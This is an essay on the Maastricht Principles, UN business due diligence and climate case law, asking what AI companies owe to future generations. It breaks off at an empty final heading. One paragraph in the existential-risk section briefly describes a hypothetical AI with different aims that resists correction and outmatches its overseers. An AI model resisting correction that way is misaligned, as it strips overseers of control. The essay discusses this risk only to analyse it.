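# The Human Rights of Future Generations, the Maastricht Principles and the Risk from AI

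## The Maastricht Principles, due diligence and the question they raise

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations are 36 statements of the duties that the living have under international law towards people not yet born. A group of human-rights experts adopted them on 3 February 2023, after a three-day seminar in Maastricht. They are not a treaty. Their central claim is that human rights have no time limit, so someone born in 2150 is as much a rights-holder as someone alive now, and a government or a company can violate that person's rights today.

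*Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) defines "future generations" as generations that do not yet exist but will exist. This excludes living children, but under the Principles children's views should carry special weight because children are closest in time to future generations.

Most of the Maastricht Principles deal with governments, and many of their examples are environmental, but two principles are relevant to artificial intelligence. Under Principle 17, one way a state can violate the rights of future generations is by developing or using AI systems that threaten those rights. Under Principle 25, companies must carry out human-rights due diligence on their effects on people not yet born, which means finding and dealing with the harm they may do. Anyone who accepts both principles has reason to ask what a company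 that builds advanced AI and its shareholders owe to people born after 2100.

### Six years of drafting

The work started in July 2017 with discussions between Fons Coomans, a professor of human rights at Maastricht University, and Rolf Künnemann of FIAN International, which campaigns for the right to food. Suárez Franco and Liebenberg, who both took part in the project, describe in *The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* how a conference in Heidelberg in April 2018 led to 26 research papers, a workshop in Geneva in 2020, and then eight working groups, with some 40 members, on subjects that included new technologies. In May 2021 the project's steering group appointed a drafting group led by Sandra Liebenberg of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, which eventually had seven members. The drafters wrote successive versions during 2022 and took comments on them,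 including from some 182 organisations and experts who had joined an online platform. The project took close to six years from the first discussions to adoption.

Academics, holders of human-rights mandates, campaigning organisations, members of Indigenous Peoples and social movements contributed to the Maastricht Principles. The drafters' own list of contributors does not include companies or governments, although the text places duties on both.

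The July 2023 version carries 58 endorsements, all made in a personal capacity, so they do not commit the endorsers' institutions. Several endorsers are prominent. Navi Pillay was UN High Commissioner for Human Rights from 2008 to 2014. Surya Deva was a former member of the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, the expert body that promotes the UN's standards for companies, and Fernanda Hopenhaym Cabrera was a member when she endorsed. The list is less independent than its length suggests, because it includes all seven drafters and five of the six people they later named as the steering group. By 2024 there were more than 75 endorsers, including organisations, according to Maastricht University's *Everyone has a voice. Including future generations*.

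The drafters say that the Maastricht Principles both clarify existing law and offer a "progressive interpretation and development" of it. A reader cannot tell from the wording of a given principle whether it states existing law or develops it. Coomans (2023), in *Towards 2122 and beyond*, a lecture from the year the Principles were adopted, spoke more bluntly of "pushing the law further".

*Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the drafters' own article-by-article explanation of the Principles. It gives the legal sources behind each principle and acknowledges at the outset that international law has no authoritative definition of "future generations". The Commentary fills 253 pages of *Human Rights Quarterly*. It covers nothing later than 30 September 2024, so it does not take account of the two opinions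 on climate change that international courts gave in 2025.

### How a text without binding force can matter

Experts meeting in Maastricht have produced similar documents before. The Limburg Principles of 1986 argued that economic and social rights, such as the right to food, bind states as firmly as civil and political ones, and the UN issued them as one of its own documents in 1987. Guidelines on violations of those rights followed in 1997, and principles on what states owe to people beyond their borders in 2011. Maastricht University's *Maastricht principles and guidelines* says that courts and UN treaty bodies have used the 1997 guidelines as a reference point, though this is the university's account of its own influence.

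Judges don't have to consult an expert text of this kind. But the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, lets its judges use the writings of leading scholars as a subsidiary means of determining what the law is, and many national judges do much the same. Suppose a treaty grants the right to life to "every human being" and leaves open whether that includes people born next century. An expert text proposes a reading and collects the support for it. An advocate then puts the reading into a brief, or a member of a UN committee puts it into a draft general comment, the committee's published interpretation of its treaty. If the judge or the committee accepts the reading, it takes on the authority of the court or committee. The expert text may get only a footnote or no mention, which makes its influence hard to trace.

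A recent Dutch case shows how non-binding material can influence a court's decision. On 28 January 2026, the Hague District Court held that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule, from climate change. Cannon (2026), in *Dutch Court Draws On ICJ Advisory Opinion*, explains that the court found a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Netherlands, and relied on advisory opinions from two international courts to reach that finding. Like the Maastricht Principles, those opinions are not binding, but they come from sitting international judges, and courts cannot be expected to give the same deference to a text by 58 individuals.

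The known uptake of the 2023 Principles by this route is modest. Ararteko, the Basque ombudsman, has presented them to the public in *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*. Coomans told Maastricht University that he and his colleagues had recommended the Principles to UN diplomats, and that an early version of the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations showed their influence. He may be right, but the most visible resemblance, a similar definition of future generations, is weak evidence, because Basson and colleagues trace the wording to a UN paper of September 2022, five months before the Principles were finalised. The two texts also differ in substance. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles*, an explainer from the time of the campaign for endorsements, describes the recognition of rights as the Principles' most important contribution because recent UN documents had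 referred only to the "interests" of future generations.

One UN body, the Committee on the Rights of the Child, has come closer. One Ocean Hub's *Considering the Human Rights of Future Generations in Ocean Governance* quotes the committee's 2023 general comment, which states that "the children constantly arriving" are also entitled to their human rights. Three of the committee's members are among the 58 endorsers of the Principles. This shows how few people are involved, but it doesn't establish that one text influenced the other.

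The International Court of Justice had the best opportunity to go further, but declined it. Both questions that the UN General Assembly put to the court about climate change referred to future generations. In its opinion of July 2025, the court asked states to pay "due regard" to those generations' interests and treated intergenerational equity, the idea that each generation must deal fairly with later ones, as an aid to interpreting other rules. According to Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, it did not expressly affirm that human rights extend to people not yet born. This assessment carries some weight because Lalonde wanted the opposite result and had helped to draft a petition that campaigners brought to the court on behalf of future generations. *Not Only Humans, Not Only the Present* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reads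 the opinion more generously, as explicit recognition of intergenerational equity. The two readings are compatible, since a court can recognise a duty of fairness to later generations without saying that those generations hold rights.

Judges have tended to stop roughly there. The Amsterdam law lecturer Burgers observes in *The future generation* that climate judgments often mention future generations but rarely invoke their rights as such. Germany's Constitutional Court did not rely on those rights in 2021, when it held parts of a national climate law unconstitutional because they pushed the heavy cuts in emissions past 2030. The freedoms it protected, as The Swaddle's *Youth Shouldn’t Have to Fix Climate Problems Created by Older Generations* recounts, were those of the complainants, who were all already alive, though some were very young. The matter is still open, as a further request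 for a climate opinion was pending before the African Court in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

### The UN Guiding Principles

The due diligence in Principle 25 comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie wrote for the UN. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, endorsed them without a vote in June 2011. Like the Maastricht Principles, the Guiding Principles do not bind companies directly, but they have much greater standing because governments supported them from the start and Ruggie had consulted business at length. France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 built on them with laws that require large companies to carry out due diligence.

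Under the Guiding Principles, every company, whatever its size, has a responsibility to respect human rights. It must avoid infringing them and must address harm it is involved in. The Principles are framed around adverse impacts, which are effects that remove or reduce a person's ability to enjoy a human right. An impact may be actual, as when a factory has poisoned a river, or potential, as when a dam might burst. Actual impacts call for remedy, and potential ones for prevention or mitigation.

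Due diligence is how a company meets this responsibility. The company first assesses its actual and potential impacts, partly by talking to the people it may affect. It then acts on the findings, which in practice requires someone in the firm with the authority and budget to make changes. Next it tracks whether the measures worked and publicly reports what it has done. The process is continuous because the company's operations and risks change.

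Few companies can address all their impacts at once, and those that cannot must begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (its scale), how many people it reaches (its scope) and whether anyone can put it right. A death is more severe than a week of withheld wages because it is a graver harm and, unlike the lost wages, cannot be put right.

What a company then has to do depends on how it came to be involved. It may cause an impact, contribute to it, or have a direct link to it through a business relationship, and an investor can find itself in each of these positions:

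- A pension fund **causes** an impact when it dismisses one of its own analysts for being pregnant. It must stop the practice and make good her loss.
- A private-equity firm **contributes** when it controls a clothing maker and sets delivery dates that it knows the factory can meet only by forced overtime. The factory manager does the forcing, but the firm has helped to bring it about. It must end its own part, use its influence over the rest and share in the remedy.
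- An index fund that owns one per cent of a mining company is **directly linked** when the miner drives a village off its land. The fund did nothing to bring about the eviction and need not compensate the villagers itself. It must still use whatever leverage it has, alone or with other shareholders, and if that fails it must consider selling.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into wide use in the early 2000s. The definition includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity could rebuild. Existential risks bear on future generations because the damage is permanent,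 so most of the people who would lose by it are not alive yet. Basson and colleagues cite a UN projection that more than 10 billion people will be born before the end of this century.

The idea of existential risk has begun to appear in human-rights law, though about the climate. In its advisory opinion *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described climate change and the irreversible decline of ecosystems as "risks of an existential nature" that call for a legal response.

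People worry about existential risk from AI because the companies building the most capable general-purpose systems say they are trying to make machines that match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, and no one yet has a reliable way to ensure that such a system will pursue the aims its makers intend. A system with somewhat different aims could have reason to resist correction, and if it were more skilled than the people overseeing it, it could succeed. People also worry that a small group might use such systems to build a biological weapon or seize power permanently. In May 2023 the heads of three of these companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People disagree about whether the danger is foreseeable enough to fall within a company's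 due diligence.

### The question

Due diligence developed around people whom a company can find and consult. The dismissed analyst has a name, the garment workers can talk to an auditor, and the villagers can send someone to the annual meeting. A company cannot identify or consult the people who may live in 2150. Can due diligence take account of people who do not yet exist?

The Maastricht Principles state that human rights law can and must protect future generations, because people not yet born already hold human rights. A more cautious view, closer to the language of the International Court of Justice, is that the living have duties concerning later generations, but those generations hold no rights until they exist. Others argue that the rights of people now alive, especially children, are enough to require whatever protection future generations need.

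## The view that the living owe duties but the unborn hold no rights

Most official texts on future generations take the more cautious view and describe what the living owe as a responsibility or a pledge. A duty can exist without a matching right. If a landlord owes his tenant repairs, she has a right to them and can sue if he refuses. Someone who ought to give to charity also has a duty, but no hungry family can sue him for the money. On the cautious view, the living have this second kind of duty towards people born in 2150, who hold no matching right.

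### The planetary trust

Much of the vocabulary of this view comes from the American international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, although she does not fully share it. In *The Planetary Trust*, Weiss (1984) borrowed from trust law, under which a trustee looks after property for someone else. She described each generation as a trustee of the planet for those who come later and also as a beneficiary, since it may use what it looks after.

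Weiss developed the theory in her 1989 book, *In Fairness to Future Generations*. Her argument starts from a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, which she summarizes in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (Weiss 2008). A generation that did not know when it would live would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as every other generation did, and to have fair use of it.

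The living therefore have three duties. The first is to conserve options, by keeping natural and cultural resources diverse enough for later people to solve their problems in their own way. The second is to conserve quality, by passing the planet on in no worse condition overall than they received it. The third is to conserve access, so that members of each generation have fair use of what their predecessors left.

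The United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, a text from the early 1990s, uses the example of a trust to show that either options or quality can be lost while the other is kept. The trust holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps them for weaker firms in the same industries, the trust loses value but stays as diverse as before. If he puts everything into one oil company, the trust may keep its value but lose its diversity. A generation could likewise keep its air and water clean and still lose much of the world's genetic diversity.

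The duties leave each generation considerable freedom. It may use up a mineral if it passes on enough income and knowledge for its successors to develop a substitute, and it does not have to guess what later people will prefer. If it lets the planet deteriorate, its successors must repair the damage, though they may spread the cost over several generations. This remedy does not help if humanity goes extinct, because there would be no successors to make the repairs.

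Weiss's theory concerns the environment and cultural heritage, and the United Nations University text warns against letting concern for future generations become a "blunt instrument" for blocking change. Its examples of likely infringements are about pollution and conservation, and include waste that nobody can confidently contain and the destruction of gene banks. But it proposes more general tests, based on whether an activity has a significant impact across space or time, whether anyone could reverse the effects at an acceptable cost, and whether many people would regard them as significant. A technology that could permanently disable human civilisation would meet all of these tests.

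Weiss also gave future generations rights, which puts her between the cautious view and the Maastricht Principles. In her theory, the rights belong to each generation as a group, whatever the number and identity of its members. This is her answer to the non-identity problem, the puzzle that an act cannot easily harm people who would never have existed without it. A guardian or representative would enforce these group rights, and a generation's members would acquire individual rights only when it is alive. The Maastricht drafters went further and ascribed rights to future "persons, groups, and peoples", as Basson and colleagues record. Weiss's rights are also moral rights at first, and lawmakers would still have to turn them into law.

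### What rights add to duties

In *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"*, Weiss (1997) accepts that her theory could do without rights, since one could follow the legal philosophers John Austin or Hans Kelsen and speak only of obligations to future generations. Austin had described a class of "absolute duties", which have no matching rights, towards people whom nobody can identify individually, such as the members of humankind at large.

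Weiss's reasons for keeping rights are practical. If the living owe only duties, they will tend to define those duties in their own favour, because the people owed them cannot object. They may also treat what they give as a kindness, which Weiss called "noblesse oblige" in 2008. If later generations have rights, she argued, people living today must consider their decisions from those generations' perspective.

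This worry is fair, but it also applies to rights. The living would define the rights of future generations and appoint the guardian who enforced them. The United Nations University text concedes that such rights have meaning only if the living respect them.

The main philosophical case for duties alone rests on the fact that future people do not exist. Skillington (2018), who favours rights, attributes this case to the economist Wilfred Beckerman and the philosopher Hillel Steiner in *Changing Perspectives on Natural Resource Heritage, Human Rights, and Intergenerational Justice*. They argue that a right must belong to somebody who can exercise it against the person who owes the duty, so the two must be alive at the same time. On this view, people of the next century may have rights once they are born, but they have none now, and the living have at most a moral responsibility to consider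 their interests.

Skillington replies with a different account of rights, from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On this account, someone has a right if their interest in something is reason enough to put another person under a duty. One future person's interest in clean water may not be strong enough to bind everyone now alive, but the combined interest of all future people is.

If Raz is correct, the cautious view is hard to maintain. Anyone who says that the living owe duties because of what future people will need has already described a right by his test. A defender of duties alone has two ways to avoid this. She can agree with Steiner that a right requires someone able to exercise it, but she must then explain why infants, who act only through guardians, have rights. Or she can say that the living owe the duty to someone else, such as other states or humanity as a whole. Lawyers have mostly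 chosen the second option without saying so.

There are also political reasons for caution. According to Skillington, a 2011 World Bank report found no direct support in international law for a rights approach between generations. It said human-rights law was better at redressing past or imminent harm than at dealing with scientific predictions. The report also warned that human rights could overload climate negotiations, because developing countries feared new conditions on aid and industrialised ones feared new legal claims. The legal assessment is now dated, since courts apply human-rights law to climate harm decades away, but the fear of new claims probably still explains much official wording.

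### From La Laguna to UNESCO

In the 1990s UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, came close to endorsing rights for future generations, then changed course. The French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, who had campaigned since the 1970s for a Bill of Rights for Future Generations, prompted the effort. In February 1994, 32 specialists, including Cousteau, met under UNESCO's sponsorship at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife to draw up a Universal Declaration of the Human Rights of Future Generations. Like the Maastricht Principles, the declaration was written by experts and was not binding.

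Saruwatari Zavala, in *Origen del concepto de generaciones futuras en el derecho internacional*, uses UNESCO's documents to reconstruct what happened next. The Director-General took the La Laguna text to the Executive Board, which is made up of a selection of member states. The Board welcomed the text but asked whether the rights were legal or moral, whether they were human rights or rights in some looser sense, and whether they belonged to individuals or groups.

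UNESCO's staff then examined whether the law could protect people who did not yet exist, and the Uruguayan jurist Héctor Gros Espiell offered an alternative text. At a later session the Board considered two drafts, one on the rights of future generations and the other on future generations and human rights. It concluded that the declaration should focus on the duties of the living. Some members asked UNESCO to replace "rights" with "interests and needs", because other international texts already referred to the interests of future generations. By November 1995, the title included "responsibilities".

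The Board's members raised difficult questions about the rights of the unborn, then chose wording that made it unnecessary to answer them, so they do not appear to have decided that the unborn lack rights. Their wording is therefore weak evidence against the rights of future generations, but it is even weaker evidence for them. Skillington cites it in favour of those rights when she treats the La Laguna text as a UNESCO declaration, which it never became.

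Governments raised few objections to the new approach. By April 1997, fifteen of them, including China, Russia and the Philippines, had replied to a draft, and all fifteen supported adopting a declaration. UNESCO's General Conference adopted one that November. Article 1 makes the present generations responsible for safeguarding the "needs and interests" of present and future generations.

UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* also states that scientific and technological progress should not "impair or compromise the preservation of the human and other species". This sentence is in an article about the human genome and biodiversity, so its drafters were presumably thinking of genetics, but the wording is broad enough to cover a risk of extinction from AI. The declaration is non-binding, and the responsibility it imposes does not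 give anyone a right to have been born into a surviving species.

### Minors Oposa v. Factoran

The court case most often cited for the rights of the unborn comes from the Philippines. A group of children, forty-two by Weiss's count, sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to stop the government from leasing large tracts of rainforest to loggers. They sued on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. A trial court dismissed the case, but in July 1993 the Supreme Court revived it.

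The court held that the children could sue on behalf of succeeding generations as well as themselves. It based this on "intergenerational responsibility" as it applies to the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology. By asserting their own right to a sound environment, the children were also performing their duty to protect that right for later generations.

Weiss reads the judgment as allowing the children to protect the rights of future generations as a class. Paul Barresi, the lawyer she was answering, used it to support a theory of individual rights. The court's reasoning fits the cautious view at least as well. The court starts from a right of living children and adds a responsibility towards their successors, and its passage on who may sue does not depend on the unborn having a right.

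Critics, including the Philippine law professor Dante Gatmaytan in 2003, have argued that the passage decided very little. The children were alive and had a constitutional right, so they could have brought the same claim without mentioning unborn generations. On this reading, the words about unborn generations were unnecessary to the decision and so do not bind later courts. In *Arigo v. Swift* (2014), a case about an American naval vessel that ran aground on a Philippine reef, Justice Marvic Leonen urged his colleagues to abandon or narrow the doctrine. He was concerned, among other things, that a judgment could bind people who had no say in how their supposed representatives argued the case.

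The practical results are also uncertain. The Supreme Court cancelled no licences and sent the case back so that the claim could proceed. Weiss notes that an executive order later cancelled 65 of the leases, but the timing does not show that the lawsuit caused this. The case is good authority for letting living children sue over long-term environmental damage, but weak authority for a right held by the unborn.

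### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

By early 2024 some UN officials were using the language of rights for future generations. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), a set of questions and answers from a group of 19 UN bodies, describes them as "both rights-holders and duty-bearers", but states that it does not aim to give definitive positions. Member states can give such positions, and eight months later they did not repeat the description.

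World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at a summit in New York in September 2024. It refers repeatedly to the "needs and interests" of future generations but never to their rights. The leaders promised to respect human rights "for all", and described investment in human rights, peace and development as the most effective way to safeguard later generations. They also promised to protect the right to health to promote the well-being of present and future generations. In each case, future people benefit from human rights, but it isn't clear that they hold them.

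The drafting history suggests that governments were wary even of duties. An earlier United Nations policy brief proposed a declaration "to define and make concrete our duties to future generations". The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from March, recalled "our obligations to future generations", but the final text refers to "our pledge" instead. *Broken Silence* (2024), an analyst's blog, compared later versions and found a similar change in a passage on human rights in general. The "promotion, protection and fulfillment" of those rights became the promotion of respect for, and observance of, those rights.

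The passage on technology also changed. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations Rev2* called for "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy technology and innovation". The leaders agreed instead to promote the "responsible and ethical use" of science, technology and innovation. The earlier wording covered the safety of the technology itself, while the final wording covers how people use it. That is a poor fit for a system that may be dangerous even when no one misuses it. The leaders separately committed to mitigating the risks of "existing, new and emerging technologies" through effective governance, but the Declaration does not mention AI by name.

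Weiss's worry would lead us to expect these changes, since the people who owed the duty were also writing it down. But the drafts do not show who asked for each change, and negotiators often prefer softer language for reasons unrelated to the subject.

The leaders made a political commitment that recognises no right of future generations and creates no legal duty towards them. Three months before the summit, Cegonho (2024), in *Safeguarding human rights for future generations*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, had predicted that the Declaration would "entail legally binding obligations". The same report shows that parliamentarians, as well as academics and campaigners, use the language of rights. A committee of the Assembly unanimously backed a draft resolution that urged European states to protect the rights of "our future generations" and listed rapid technological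 advances among the risks to those rights. The committee's members, however, do not have to carry out what they recommend.

### The international courts

The International Court of Justice first gave serious attention to future generations in a case about a technology that could end civilisation. In 1996, answering the UN General Assembly's question about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful, the court said they could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". It described the environment as the living space of human beings, "including generations unborn". It then held that anyone applying the law on the use of force to nuclear weapons had to consider their ability to harm future generations.

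As Weiss acknowledges, this gave future generations a place only in the application of existing law. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented, wanted the court to recognise their rights, which he thought had already "woven themselves into international law", but the court did not do so. The interests of future generations also did not settle the outcome, because the majority could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

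The court's climate opinion of July 2025 follows the same pattern with a fuller explanation. Much like Weiss, the judges described the living as trustees who must pass on dignified conditions of life. But they used intergenerational equity only to interpret existing duties under treaties and customary law, so the principle creates no new duty or right.

The duties to protect the climate are binding, and the court explained that states owe them to the international community as a whole or to all the parties to a treaty. One state can therefore hold another responsible without showing that it has suffered particular damage, and without anyone having to speak for a future person. This is the legal version of the reply to Raz that a duty can protect people not yet born while somebody else holds the claim.

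The Inter-American Court of Human Rights came closer to recognising a right. In Advisory Opinion 32, published earlier the same month, it derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment. The individual side of this right protects each person, and the collective side protects the shared interest of present and future generations in a stable climate, so future generations are among the intended beneficiaries of a human right. But a collective right of this kind is closer to Weiss's group rights than to the Maastricht claim that each person born in 2150 is a rights-holder today. The court also treated fairness between generations as a principle that should guide states, and it set out duties for them, including a duty to regulate companies.

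Both opinions are advisory and concern the climate, so a lawyer could apply them to AI only by analogy. The International Court's reasoning would be easier to extend, because a principle of interpretation can apply to any rule about serious harm, while the Inter-American right is tied to the climate system.

The rulings since then, including the Bonaire judgment, have not clearly recognised rights held by the unborn. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may go further when it answers the request that the Pan African Lawyers Union filed in May 2025. The African Charter gives rights to "peoples" as well as to individuals, including a right to a satisfactory environment. A people outlasts its members, so the court could extend protection to later generations without first deciding whether an unborn individual can hold a right.

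### The consequence for companies

The UN Guiding Principles cover internationally recognised human rights, which include at least those in the main UN human rights texts and the core labour standards. If people born in 2150 hold none of these rights, a company's conduct today has no adverse human rights impact on them under the Guiding Principles, and its due diligence does not have to consider them.

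Suppose an AI company assesses the risk that one of its systems will cause damage lasting for centuries. The scope of the impact includes everyone now alive whom the system might harm, but not the billions of people who may be born later, so harm to them, however severe, cannot raise the risk's priority for the company. The Guiding Principles do not require the company to consider these people, though the phrase "at a minimum" leaves it free to do so.

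The official texts place duties on states, or on "present generations" in general, but not on companies. Those duties can bind a company only through some other legal route.

Environmental law can require a company to prevent damage to a river or the atmosphere even if nobody holds a right to it. France's 2017 due diligence law, for example, covers serious environmental harm alongside human rights. For an AI company, such duties would cover the emissions of its data centres. They would do little about a system that escaped its operators' control, because the harm would not come through the environment.

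A duty of care, the general legal duty not to expose others to unreasonable harm, has more potential. In 2021 the Hague District Court relied on the Dutch version of this duty when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions. The court allowed the campaign group Milieudefensie to represent the interests of present and future generations of Dutch residents, but not those of the whole world's population. In November 2024 an appeal court overturned the order because it could not derive a specific percentage cut for a single company, though it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The case shows that a court can let somebody argue for future generations without first deciding that they have rights. However, the reasoning drew partly on the human rights of people already alive, so the case does not show that a court would recognise a duty of care based on future generations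 alone.

Legislation would be more direct. The International Court held in its climate opinion that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. A government could likewise require AI developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and justify this by its responsibility to later generations. The company would then owe a legal duty set out in statute, which its shareholders could read. Until such a law passes, the cautious view leaves most of the decision to the company.

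## The view that the rights of living people are enough

On this view, human-rights law can protect the future through people who are already alive, above all children. It needs neither the new class of rights-holders in the Maastricht Principles nor the new legislation on which the cautious view mostly depends. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100. If something a company does today could kill her at that age, her own right to life is at stake, whether or not people born after her also have rights.

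Claimants have made this argument in court, mostly in climate cases. The argument also has a political version, in which appeals to future generations are both unnecessary and harmful because they distract from injustice among living people.

### Neubauer v. Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) set out the legal argument most fully in *Neubauer v. Germany*. Its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) deals with four complaints against the German climate law of December 2019. The complainants included ten German minors, people living on or near the German coast, and fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal. The law required Germany to cut its emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly limits until then but left the government to set the later ones.

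The complainants argued that these limits were too generous to keep global warming to 1.5°C. They relied mainly on their rights to life, health and property, and this part of the case failed. The court accepted that the right to life obliges the state to protect people from climate change, including harm that is still years away, but it left parliament wide discretion over how to do so. Parliament would breach the duty only if it did nothing, chose plainly unsuitable or inadequate measures, or fell well short of the goal. Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law, and it could still adapt to some of the warming.

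The complainants won on a different ground, their freedom after 2030, which only one of the four complaints had raised explicitly. Carbon dioxide is almost impossible to remove from the atmosphere, so any limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the court interpreted this to mean that Germany must eventually become climate neutral. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, so the more of its allowance Germany used before 2030, the more severely the state would have to restrict people's freedom afterwards and the less time they would have to find alternatives.

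Suppose a country may emit 100 units in all and has used 80 by 2030. Its government must then ration the last 20 among people who still own petrol cars and gas boilers.

The court held that the law already had an "advance interference-like effect" on the complainants' later freedom, so the burden had to be proportionate. It said one generation must not use up much of the carbon budget while making little effort to cut emissions, leaving drastic cuts to the next. The complainants could sue immediately because the emissions were irreversible and a case brought in the 2030s might come too late. The court gave Parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the reductions after 2030.

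This argument helped only people who would live under the later German restrictions. It did not help the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, although the court recognised that climate change exposes them to particular danger.

The court also said that the complainants were asserting their own rights, and that neither unborn persons nor entire future generations have "subjective fundamental rights", meaning rights that the holder can enforce. The state's duty to protect life can extend to future generations, but only as an "objective" duty, which binds the state without giving anyone not yet born a claim. *Of carbon budgets, factual uncertainties and intergenerational equity*, an article on the decision, accordingly describes the court's innovation as a duty to respect the future rights of generations now living. Basson and colleagues cite the case as part of a trend towards letting young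 people sue for themselves and for future generations, but in this case the court let them sue only for themselves.

*Neubauer* is also weaker evidence than it first appears that living people's rights are enough. The complainants' freedom was at risk mainly because Article 20a would force the state to restrict emissions later, and that article exists partly to protect future generations. Without such a duty, Parliament could have allowed high emissions both before and after 2030. The complainants would then have suffered more heat and flooding, but they would have had no comparable complaint about lost freedom.

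Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent and bringing climate neutrality forward to 2045. But according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, the government later reversed parts of the amended law. Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens then brought a new case. They included Luisa Neubauer, the activist after whom the first case was named.

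### Sacchi and KlimaSeniorinnen

International bodies have been stricter about who can complain. In 2019, in *Sacchi v. Argentina*, sixteen children from twelve countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey had failed to prevent foreseeable harm from climate change.

The committee's 2021 decisions were encouraging because they accepted that a state can be responsible for the effects of its emissions on children abroad, and that these children had shown enough personal harm to count as victims at that preliminary stage. The committee noted that climate change could affect them throughout their lives. But it rejected the complaints because the children had not first tried the national courts, so it never decided whether any state had violated their rights. It also did not treat later generations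 as victims. The procedure is open only to people who say that a state has violated their own rights, or to someone acting for them.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in protecting living people in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, decided in April 2024. The applicants were four women in their eighties and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who face a higher risk of death in heatwaves. By sixteen votes to one, the court held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because the Swiss authorities had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on national emissions.

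The four women nevertheless lost their individual claims. To count as a victim, each had to show that climate change exposed her to especially intense harm and that she had a pressing need for protection. The court feared that a looser test would let almost anyone sue. It allowed the association to bring the case instead, partly because those who will bear the heaviest burdens of climate change have little say in today's decisions.

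The judges said that states' obligations under the European Convention extend to people now alive. They also acknowledged that future generations would probably bear an increasingly severe burden and could not take part in present decisions. They therefore wanted states to act immediately and set intermediate targets, so that later generations would not be left with a disproportionate share of the work.

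In effect, the judges protected later generations through the rights of women who are unlikely to see 2050. This is good evidence that a claimant can win measures that benefit people born after her, even if she is old and unlikely to live through the worst of the harm. On the same day, the court rejected a case by six young people from Portugal against their own country and 32 others. It held that they had not used the Portuguese courts first and that the other states had no jurisdiction over them, and their youth did not change either finding.

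Sulyok's *Transforming the Rule of Law* finds that courts appear increasingly willing to protect future generations against arbitrary treatment by today's decision-makers. Colombia's Supreme Court, for example, discussed the environmental rights of future generations in 2018, when it ordered the government to protect the Amazon. But *Neubauer* and *KlimaSeniorinnen* show that a court can give future people considerable protection without treating them as rights-holders, so the trend is compatible with relying on the rights of living people.

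### Children as substitutes

Children make good claimants because they are alive, hold recognised rights and will live longest with the results of today's decisions. The same qualities can lead people to treat them as representatives of everyone who comes later, which the human-rights scholar Aoife Nolan has warned against. In a passage that Basson and colleagues quote, she writes that courts may reduce children's constitutional rights to "future generations rights by other means".

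She worries partly about children themselves. A nine-year-old needs a school place and a doctor this year. If judges and campaigners value the child mainly as a link to people in the next century, they may neglect those needs, or judge the child's case by what it would do for others.

Later generations can also lose when living children stand in for them. Suppose a government can choose between two stores for nuclear waste, one that will leak after 130 years and another that will not leak but costs twice as much. Every child now alive would be better off with the cheaper store, since the state could spend the savings on their education and they would be dead before the leak. A lawyer who represented only these children would have no reason to object.

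Young people's opinions are a similarly limited guide to what later people need. Cegonho suggests in his report to European parliamentarians that young people's priorities can be a "possible indicator" of the threats to later generations. They are probably a better indicator than pensioners' priorities, at least for dangers that will develop over the next few decades. But young people also worry about immediate problems, such as finding a job, and they have no special insight into what people will need in the 2200s.

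The Maastricht definition of future generations excludes living children, which avoids treating them as a substitute for people not yet born. The drafters add that children should not be the only ones who have to speak for the unborn.

### Humphreys and his critics

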